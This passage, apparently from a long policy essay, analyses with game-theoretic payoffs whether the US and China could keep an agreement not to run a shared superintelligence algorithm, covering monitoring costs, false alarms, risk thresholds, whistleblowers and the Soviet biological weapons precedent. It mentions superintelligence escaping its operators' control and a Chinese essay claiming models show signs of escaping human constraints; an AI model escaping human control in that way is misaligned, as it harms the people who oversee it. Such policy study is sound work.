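| Shared algorithm that needs 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 days | 5.8 | 157 |

If a secret run needs 10²⁸ FLOP, monitoring is slightly too expensive, so somewhat cheaper inspections or a slightly smaller hidden stock would save the agreement. If it needs 10²⁶, monitoring costs about 100 times too much, and no plausible improvement in inspections would make up the difference. Even if inspectors found the run on its first day, the other government would have only one day to respond. However, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that the most advanced systems may continue to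 need large clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor.

The time a superintelligence needs after training could lengthen these windows. If the copies had to work for six months before they could do anything decisive, even the two-day training run would leave a window of about six months. The six-month run would leave a year, and deterrence would then require 0.86, which is feasible. Nobody has evidence on how long this stage would take. With an efficient algorithm, it makes up nearly the whole window, so the agreement's stability depends mainly on its length.

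### The invented payoffs

Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values assigned to survival and strategic control. These values matter a great deal, particularly for superintelligence, which might give its owner more control than any earlier technology. If control were worth 10 instead of 4 in Gan's formulas, deterrence would need a 54 per cent chance of detection instead of 32 per cent, and the critical window would lengthen from 6.9 to 8.7 months. Between equal countries with a decisive lead of 12 months, support would then end at month 7.4 instead of month 12.4.

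The division of control also matters. Gan assumes each country gets half, whether they cooperate or end up in a contested race. If the leader would get 55 per cent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so in the main example support ends at month 10.8 rather than 18.9. At 60 per cent, it ends at month 2.9. Giving both countries the algorithm might help by making their expected shares more equal, unless the country with more declared chips still expects to win the race.

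A different model gives a similar picture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. If *U* is the value of winning, *D* the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *P* the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, the agreement holds when

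*U* × (1 − *D*) × *P* < 1

If winning is worth *U* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, a government complies as long as cheating first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that monitoring could plausibly detect cheating fast enough to keep the chance below this limit. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between a state that is content with what it has (*U* close to 1) and one that values every additional resource equally (*U* between 2 and 10). If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. A secret run of a ready-made algorithm might give the cheater a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the agreement would then fail even at 1.5.

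Doubt about the algorithm itself may help the agreement hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a mutual pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if states are moderately uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. Confidence that it can be built encourages racing, because the country that is behind becomes desperate and the one ahead becomes sure of itself. Sharing a working algorithm would remove much of this uncertainty, though some would remain until one side had tested the algorithm at full scale.

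### Disputed findings and false alarms

Real findings are often disputed, but Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and public. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reports that the INF Treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles after 1988. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s on its territory, and Washington learned for the first time that the missiles were there and in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. None of the three countries was a party to the treaty, so it wasn't clear that Moscow had broken it. If American intelligence found a hidden cluster that a Chinese company operated in a third country, Beijing could similarly argue that it hadn't broken the agreement, and a dispute of a few months could use up the whole response window.

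False alarms are a more basic problem. Avenhaus shows that they can rule out an equilibrium in which the inspected state always complies. If it always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop inspecting, and the state would then have a reason to cheat. Instead, both sides act unpredictably, with the inspector sometimes inspecting and the state sometimes cheating. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit publicly to inspecting and to a fixed rate of false alarms. The state complies if it believes this commitment.

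Such a commitment would require Washington and Beijing to agree beforehand on what counts as proof of a secret run. A strict standard would miss small projects, while a loose one would sometimes lead to false accusations. In Gan's model a finding restarts the race, so a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. If the monitoring had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in five years would be 45 per cent. The two governments would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it, but if the algorithm were efficient, they might not have time.

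The inspector should, however, keep the dates of inspections secret. In one of Avenhaus's models, an inspector makes one visit during the year and a thorough check at the end, and the violator gains more the longer the cheating goes undetected. If both checks are perfectly reliable, the penalty needed to deter cheating is at least half the gain from a full year of undetected cheating when the violator can see that the visit has taken place, but only about 37 per cent of that gain when it can't.

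### A single round of decisions

Gan's game covers the decisions at a single review date. A government that starts to advance can't stop or go back into hiding, and the two sides have no later dealings. Gan suggests that renewing the agreement repeatedly could make it easier to keep, because governments that expect to need each other have more reason to comply. Repetition works well against small violations, which the victim can answer in the next round, but poorly against a successful breakout, because the cheater then no longer needs the victim's cooperation.

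Repetition could shorten the agreement. If both governments can calculate that support will end at month 18.9, they know in month 18 that a race is about to start. Continuing to cooperate is then worth less than 2.5 to each of them, so they are more tempted to start early, which may make the agreement end even earlier. Gan avoids this problem by holding the payoffs fixed at every review date. An agreement with no planned end, such as a promise never to run a shared algorithm, would need either cheaper monitoring or a larger benefit from cooperation as chips improved.

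### Whether a government would answer

Deterrence also requires the victim to respond when it detects a secret run. In Gan's model, the victim restarts its own programme if the contested race is better for it than waiting (*R* > *S*). With the baseline values, restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and adds 0.8 in cost and risk, so the threat to restart is credible, though not by a wide margin.

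The leader's threat to restart development stops being credible if the race is dangerous enough. Gan bases the payoffs on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe when both sides race, but Gan's simulation of a race using AI Futures Project estimates gives 80 per cent. At that risk, restarting would recover only 0.4, while the additional development cost alone is 0.6. The leader would rather wait, and a follower that expected this would not fear being discovered. Gan calculates that safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but that support for the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Lower risks don't necessarily help. When Gan reduces the catastrophe risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that support ends almost immediately.

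The history of arms control gives little reason to expect a firm response to violations. *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (Perkovich and Acton, 2010) argues that, for a world without nuclear weapons, enforcement is both harder and more important than verification. Experts at the arms control project Deep Cuts call the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and cite North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

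If one government secretly ran the shared algorithm, the other could quickly start its own run because it would have no research to catch up on. But both had agreed that the system was too dangerous to run. If Washington discovered a secret run in Beijing and believed that each additional superintelligence made a catastrophe much more likely, running its own might leave it worse off than doing nothing. Beijing could anticipate Washington's dilemma before starting its secret run.

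## When a government would refrain without being watched

A government too afraid of the algorithm to respond to a rival's secret run might also be too afraid to start its own. If both governments were this afraid, the agreement could hold without inspectors. The commenter who raised the question of secret runs thought this was possible but difficult. Gan's payoff formulas allow a rough estimate of how dangerous a government would have to think the algorithm is before it would refrain from running it.

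### How much danger is enough

In Gan's model the risk of catastrophe is higher if both governments advance than if only one does. For a shared algorithm it is simpler to assume one risk, *p*, that applies as soon as anybody runs it. Both governments would be running the same method, with the same flaws, and the first superintelligence would probably decide the outcome. The four payoffs are then:

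- Both refrain: *C* = (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *d*
- A government runs alone: *T* = (1 − *p*)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c*
- Both run: *R* = (1 − *p*)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *c*
- A government waits while the other runs: *S* = (1 − *p*)*Y* − *d*

*Y* is the value of survival and *Z* the value of strategic control. *χ* is a government's share of control when neither side breaks out, *p*₀ is the risk that remains if nobody runs the algorithm, and *c* and *d* are the costs of running and of pausing. With Gan's values (*Y* = 1, *Z* = 4, *χ* = ½, *p*₀ = 0.1, *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2), *C* is always 2.5. The results below are an illustration based on Gan's formulas and do not appear in Gan's paper.

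| Risk *p* | Runs alone (*T*) | Both run (*R*) | Waits (*S*) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Run, whatever the rival does |
| 34% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Run if the rival runs; no preference if it refrains |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Refrain if the rival refrains; no preference if it runs |
| 80% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Refrain, whatever the rival does |

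Below 34 per cent, a government does better by running even if it is sure its rival will refrain, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 70 per cent, it refrains even if it knows its rival is running. In between, they are in an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, in which each wants to refrain if the other does and to run if the other runs.

The figure of 70 per cent depends heavily on the assumed cost of running the algorithm. The difference between joining the race and waiting is *R* − *S* = (1 − *p*)*χZ* − (*c* − *d*). *Y* drops out because, once the rival is running the algorithm, a government faces the same danger whether or not it joins in. It compares only its share of control, if everybody survives, with the extra cost of running. Gan chose that cost with a national research programme in mind, and running an efficient algorithm would cost much less. If running cost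 no more than pausing, a government whose rival was running the algorithm would wait only if it thought catastrophe was certain. An efficient algorithm therefore gives a government less reason to hold back, and it also makes a run easier to hide.

| Assumption | Refrains if the rival refrains, from | Refrains even if the rival runs, from |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 34% | 70% |
| Control worth 2 instead of 4 | 20% | 40% |
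| Control worth 10 instead of 4 | 45% | 88% |
| Running costs no more than pausing | 46% | 100% |
| Each run adds its own, independent risk | 34% | 36% |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on whether a second superintelligence adds to the danger. If it does, a frightened government has a good reason not to join in. But two systems built with the same algorithm would probably fail in the same way, so their risks would not be independent. The true figure is between 36 and 70 per cent for Gan's costs, and higher for a cheap algorithm.

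The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) gives a much lower threshold. Its model assigns a value of 0 to nobody building superintelligence, *W* to winning, −*W* to losing and −*D* to doom. If the rival refrains, refraining is the best response once *p*, the probability that building superintelligence ends in doom, reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

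The gap between 10 and 34 per cent comes mostly from how bad a catastrophe is assumed to be. In Gan's example, a government that survives with half the control has a payoff of 3. A breakout adds 2 and a catastrophe subtracts 3, so the loss is only one and a half times the gain. The post's formula gives 40 per cent for that ratio, and Gan's costs and background risk explain the difference between 40 and 34.

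Someone who counts every future generation would choose a very large ratio. A government that thinks mainly of its own survival might not, because it regards conquest and extinction as nearly the same loss. A leader's personal motives could lower the ratio further. One reader of the post pointed out that superintelligence could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

### Acting on a belief about the rival

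Since the runs are secret, a government never learns which column of the game it is in. It has only *q*, its confidence in the rival's promise. It refrains if

*q*(*C* − *T*) + (1 − *q*)(*S* − *R*) ≥ 0

The first term is what it gains by refraining if the rival refrains too, and the second is what it loses by refraining if the rival is running. With Gan's values the minimum *q* is (1.4 − 2*p*)/(3*p* − 0.3):

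| Risk *p* | Minimum confidence in the rival (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 34% | 100% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 0% |

A government that fears the algorithm can therefore refrain with considerably less trust in its rival. At a risk of 40 per cent, it runs the algorithm if it sees more than one chance in three that its rival is already doing so. At a risk of 50 per cent, it runs it only if that chance exceeds two in three. Cheap monitoring adds little. The rise in *q* after a quiet year, from 50 to 59 per cent, would lower the risk at which a government refrains by only two points, from 44 to 42 per cent.

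The same reasoning weakens the post's figure of 10 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk of doom at exactly 10 per cent refrains only if it is certain that its rival will too. If it puts the risk at 20 per cent, it needs to be 44 per cent confident that its rival will refrain. The post acknowledges that "the hard part is verification and assurance", which is the whole difficulty when the algorithm can be hidden.

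It also quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here because building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, while a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. If the other side secretly builds a superintelligence and aligns it tolerably well, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concludes that refraining makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That threshold is too high for a government with some confidence in its rival, but about right for one with almost none.

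Each government's choice also depends on what it thinks the other believes. Suppose Washington and Beijing both privately put the risk at 50 per cent, and each would refrain if it were at least 33 per cent confident that the other would too. If Washington sees only a 25 per cent chance that Beijing takes the danger that seriously, and expects Beijing to run the algorithm otherwise, its confidence that Beijing will refrain, *q*, is at most 25 per cent, so Washington runs the algorithm. Both governments can therefore be frightened enough to refrain and still run it, because neither knows the other is frightened too.

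### The argument that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* makes the most developed argument for restraint out of self-interest. It accepts two assumptions behind most calls for a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. It argues that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

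A rival that sees such a project coming would regard it as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. If nobody attacks, the builder may lose control of the system. A system able to defeat any army would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, and a decisive lead requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a system that obeys would give enormous power to the few people who command it, and in the United States they could overpower the institutions the project was meant to defend.

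If both governments understand this, each prefers that both refrain. The paper illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state would refrain even if it were only about 11 per cent confident that its rival would do the same.

In another example in the same paper, however, Washington chooses to build a superintelligence. It believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling one, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. Because it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it accepts a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent risk. A state like this, which cares only about survival and expects to win if it runs the algorithm, refrains only if the probability that its rival is running it is no higher than the risk of losing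 control. At a risk of 10 per cent, *q* would have to be at least 90 per cent.

The paper shows that a catastrophe would be severe and gives reasons why haste makes one more likely, but it deliberately takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It therefore does not establish that the risk is high enough for a government to refrain without being watched.

An efficient algorithm would also weaken one reason for restraint, the fear of a preventive attack. That fear restrains a government only if others can see its project. *The Manhattan Trap* expects that they will, because superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, but it acknowledges in a footnote that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of the training runs. A government with a few hundred thousand hidden chips would have much less reason to fear an attack, though it could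 still fear losing control of the AI and fear its own operators.

Readers of an online summary of *The Manhattan Trap* raised related objections. One recalled an industry analyst's view that secret frontier AI work might need only a few hundred of a country's smartest people and a few thousand chips. Another thought governments were already racing in ways they could deny, through military contracts, export restrictions and the appointment of friendly people to company boards. A third argued that commercial pressure would outweigh international concerns and restore the prisoner's dilemma.

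The most serious objection was that the analysis switches between the interests of citizens and those of the state or the people who run it. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries even when a one-sided breakout is best for the state or its leaders. A president who expects to command the system gains from the concentration of power that the paper counts as a danger, while a leader who expects to lose out to generals or company executives has reason to avoid it. Whether that danger gives a government reason to refrain therefore depends on who would control the system, and a leader who orders a secret programme would probably expect to control it.

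### When the prisoner's dilemma returns

Other researchers treat the choice between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game as an open matter that depends on the stakes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. Whoever finishes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *k*. A careful country facing an accelerating one still finishes first with probability *x*. Accelerating against a careful rival then pays if

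(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *k*

If *k* is larger, the two countries are in a coordination game and can keep a bargain. With *A* at 10 and *B* at 2, a shared cost above 2.4 is enough if caution leaves a country with a 20 per cent chance of finishing first. But a country that has promised not to run a finished algorithm has practically no chance of finishing first against one that runs it, so the cost would have to exceed 4.

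Abraham and colleagues also find that patience helps. If the decisive system is unlikely to arrive in any one period, the ordinary benefits of steady progress count for more and cooperation is easier to sustain. If both governments had a working algorithm, the system could arrive in the next period, and most of this effect would disappear. Root's follow-up for the same organisation, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds existential risks that accumulate over time and concludes that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

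In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual acceleration is also always an equilibrium. Once one country has accelerated, both already face the shared harm, so the other might as well accelerate too. Gan's formulas give the same result when running the algorithm is cheap. A government that fears the system may want both sides to refrain, but that fear rarely leads it to refrain alone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whose findings on uncertainty favour a pause, is more optimistic about refraining alone. The paper describes the contest with five quantities:

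- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost *K* of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- uncertainty *σ* about whether anyone can build superintelligence
- the safety level *s*, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races

At the paper's safety level, a race won by a racing state ends in catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. The paper bases this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of about 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Such surveys are very uncertain, according to the paper.

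The cost *K* then determines which of four "worlds" the two states are in. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be so costly. In Preemption, both race, even though they may expect it to end badly. Trust is the assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both follow the same policy, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* be the boost that a racing state gets against a pausing one. A state pauses against a pausing rival if

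*K* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

and against a racing rival if

*K* ≥ *sW*(*e*ᴮ − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Two governments with the same algorithm would be close to equal. With *P* = ½, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses, from *K* = | Pauses even if the rival races, from *K* = |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
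| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, the two states can agree on a pause if a catastrophe is just 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. If it is about nine times as bad, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. Many people would consider extinction easily bad enough to meet both conditions.

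If one state is well ahead, the two have different thresholds. Under the first row's conditions, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning on equal terms pauses once *K* reaches 1.35, even if the laggard is racing. The laggard keeps racing until *K* reaches 3.56. The range between these values is the paper's world of Subversion, where sharing the algorithm would help by narrowing the gap.

But pausing in this model leaves a state better placed than promising never to run a finished algorithm would. The pausing state keeps working, more slowly and safely, and in the table's first row it still wins about 18 per cent of the time against an equal rival that races. A government that has switched off a working algorithm has almost no chance against one that is running it. If that 18 per cent falls to zero and the winner takes everything, no value of *K* makes a state pause while its rival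 races. The low thresholds in the table's last column therefore fit two governments that are still doing research much better than two that already have the algorithm.

### Different estimates of the danger

These calculations use the same risk estimate for both governments. If their estimates differ, the lower one determines what both do. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 50 per cent and Beijing at 25. With Gan's values, Beijing would get 2.95 from running the algorithm alone and 2.5 from refraining, so it runs the algorithm even if it is certain that Washington will refrain. If Washington knows Beijing's estimate, it expects Beijing to run the algorithm and prefers to run it too, even though it sees an even chance that this ends in catastrophe.

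Sharing the algorithm could bring the estimates closer together, since both sides could test small versions and compare results. But it may not bring them close enough, because large systems might behave badly even if small ones behave well. In the surveys, even specialists with access to the same evidence disagree widely.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar problem inside each government as the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors can each take a dangerous step and all misjudge the danger somewhat, the least cautious one determines the outcome. The paper also quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red".

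Changes of leadership make this worse. If every new American administration had a 10 per cent chance of judging the algorithm safe enough to run, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five would do so. China changes its leaders less often, but one leader there can decide with fewer people to object. In both countries, cautious officials in a large bureaucracy can delay a programme or leak it. But a secret run needs few people, and those who fear the system most would probably refuse to take part, so the team would be mostly optimists.

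Partial progress on alignment can increase the risk of catastrophe, because the two governments refrain only while they expect to lose control. Suppose that research reduces *p* from 50 to 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, two governments that trusted each other would refrain, and the remaining risk of catastrophe would be 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, each does better by running the algorithm, so both run it and the risk rises to 30 per cent.

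The Manhattan Project is a small precedent. Some of its scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The project went ahead after calculations showed that the risk was very small. A government that refrains from running the algorithm only because of the danger will look for a similar calculation, and the people who want to run it will be eager to supply one.

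The best reply is that research could continue past the dangerous middle stage. If *p* fell below the 10 per cent risk that remains anyway, running the algorithm would no longer add to the risk. Rendall and colleagues favour joint work on safety because it raises the chance that whoever runs a superintelligence first knows how to align it. Joint work would also keep a government from discovering a better method alone and secretly lowering its own estimate of *p*. But the governments would still have to refrain while *p* fell from 34 to 10 per cent, when fear would no longer stop them and only monitoring could. Rendall and colleagues also warn that apparent success could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

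Deterrence can also fail if one side is too afraid. Suppose that Washington puts the risk at 75 per cent and Beijing at 25, and that each knows the other's estimate. Washington would not start its own run even if it caught Beijing running the algorithm, because waiting is worth slightly more to it than joining. Beijing can therefore expect the full 2.95 from a secret run, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. Gan finds the same loss of credibility when a race carries an 80 per cent risk. If Washington instead put the risk at 50 per cent, it would respond with its own run, Beijing would get 1.45 when caught, and a 30 per cent chance of discovery in time would be enough to deter it. A very frightened government therefore needs a way to respond to a secret run without building its own superintelligence.

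### Biological weapons

Governments have given up dangerous weapons without inspections before. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop making biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The country had run an offensive programme since the Second World War, and no treaty yet required it to stop. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970.

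Fear of losing control was only part of the reason for this unilateral restraint. American officials also doubted that germs were of much use on a battlefield, where they act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops. They worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. And the United States could deter or answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. In Gan's terms, *Z* was small. If control is worth 2 instead of 4, a government whose rival runs the algorithm refrains once the risk reaches 40 per cent. If control is worth no more than survival, it refrains at any risk. Few people who believe in superintelligence expect control of it to be worth so little.

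The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, helped to administer it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had only suspicions and fragments of evidence until Vladimir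 Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a common danger. The American case partly supports this, but the Soviet case shows that a government can know a weapon is hard to control, promise to give it up, and build it anyway. Soviet scientists handled anthrax, plague and smallpox every day, yet their government continued the programme even after the accident at Sverdlovsk.

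Disbelief contributed to this. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. Washington really had stopped, but because nobody could confirm it, Moscow's *q* stayed close to zero. Beijing could likewise disbelieve a sincere American decision not to run a superintelligence.

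The United States did not resume its offensive programme in the 1980s, although it publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. It behaved like a government that refrains even when its rival does not. It could take that risk because the hidden Soviet stocks did not cancel out the American nuclear deterrent. The violation lasted about twenty years without deciding the Cold War, whereas a secret superintelligence might become decisive within months.

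### What Washington and Beijing believe

Neither government has published an estimate of the risk, so the nearest public figures come from company leaders. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have named probabilities of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only that the risk is not zero. A figure of 10 or 15 per cent is far below 34 per cent, so a government that adopted it would refrain only if it considered a catastrophe many times worse than a victory is good and also trusted its rival.

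*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that officials are growing more concerned. It cites the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order requiring developers to share safety test results. The trend is less steady than this suggests, since President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. American public opinion is more consistent. In polls the paper also cites, 64 per cent of Americans say nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

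In China, the clearest statement came in November 2026 from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted that month in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Xi Jinping has also mentioned loss of control in a speech.

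An essay in a party journal shows which worries officials may express in public, but not what the leadership would do with a working algorithm. A government planning a secret run would have good reason to publish such an essay. China's actions are somewhat better evidence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". However, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Even if China is not racing now, while it has fewer chips than the US, it might act differently once an efficient algorithm made its chips sufficient.

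American statements point more clearly towards running the algorithm. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration, from a New York Times article of September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that America leads China and will keep doing so. The article's headline reported his view that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration, which says it aims for "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025 it also set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who, by Rendall and colleagues' account, included most of the government's AI specialists.

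American policy does not always match this language. The administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win a race to superintelligence would be very unlikely to do. Bessent's concern about terrorists and criminals suggests that the administration takes some dangers of powerful AI seriously, though he was talking about misuse by others, not a system that escapes its operators' control.

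Talk of a race could also cause one. Rendall and colleagues fear that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold, and *Against racing to AGI* argues more generally that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Even a Chinese leadership that put the risk at 50 per cent would refrain only if it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that Washington was refraining too, and it would have to weigh that possibility against the American president's public statements.

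## Detecting and answering a secret run

Since neither government can rely on the other's fear, each will want to know what the other is doing. Even if inspectors miss the hidden chips, a secret run still needs people to prepare the site, operate the system and act on its answers, and some of them may talk.

### Whistleblowers, defectors and spies

The risk of a leak depends first on how many people know about the run. Developers credited 287 contributors on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists omit others who might notice a violation, such as the crews who build and maintain data centres. But a government could restrict a secret run to a small, vetted and closely watched group. It would need fewer engineers if AI systems did much of the engineering, and fewer researchers if it already had the algorithm.

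Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who knows has a 1 per cent chance each year of telling the other side, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them has done so is then:

| People who know | After two days | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2% | 14% | 60% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 78% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 99% | over 99% |

With 500,000 chips, training would take about two days for a system requiring 10²⁶ FLOP and six months for one requiring 10²⁸ FLOP. If an efficient algorithm made the shorter run possible, few people would have time to reveal it during training. Preparation would take longer, because the government would first have to divert the chips, house them and supply them with power. The other side would therefore have more than two days to detect the project, although construction workers may not know there is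 anything to reveal if they believe they are building an ordinary military computer centre.

Real whistleblowers are often slow. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and at least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Yet the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuous and its end is known. The sample probably makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is, since it contains only well-known cases in which somebody reported, and 73 per cent of them are American.

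Speaking out would be harder in a secret government programme. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample reported first to someone inside their own organisation, and doing that here would warn the people in charge of the run. At least 57 per cent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend rewards of perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine, but nobody can fine Beijing or Washington for a secret run. The other government would have to pay the reward, and the informant's own government would treat accepting it as treason.

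Baker and colleagues suggest a formal programme in which employees regularly meet the other side's inspectors in person and answer a narrow set of agreed questions. This would help at declared laboratories, but the staff of a hidden site would not be on the list of employees to interview.

Defectors can reveal more, but nobody can plan for them. The Soviet biological weapons programme had been running for well over a decade when Pasechnik defected to Britain. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Intelligence agencies can recruit spies and intercept messages without the other government's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.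 Espionage is probably the best of these sources for detecting a secret run, because agencies don't have to wait for someone to come forward.

### Missing researchers and sudden gains

The exchange of laboratory staff proposed in the Plan A discussion would give each government another source of information. Resident foreigners would know who the best researchers are and would notice if several stopped coming to work. A similar absence has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

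This worked because the Manhattan Project needed physicists whom everyone in the field knew. A team that only has to run a finished algorithm could consist of competent engineers who have never published anything. The disappearance of famous researchers from public view is therefore better evidence of a project that still has discoveries to make than of a secret run.

The results of a secret run might also reveal it. A country might break codes it previously could not, find security flaws at an unusual rate, or present a new aircraft years ahead of schedule. However, these signs would appear only once the system worked, and legal AI systems that keep making discoveries could also explain them. A careful government would also hide the source of its success. In the Second World War, the British sent reconnaissance aircraft over enemy convoys they had already located by reading German messages,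 so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. A government whose superintelligence had found a way to disable the rival's data centres would have strong reason to save that method for a single occasion.

### Lie detectors

The AI Futures Project is very confident that no covert project would exist by 2040 in its scenario, because of better technology such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI verification. Without this technology it is less sure, but still thinks discovery would be very likely. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

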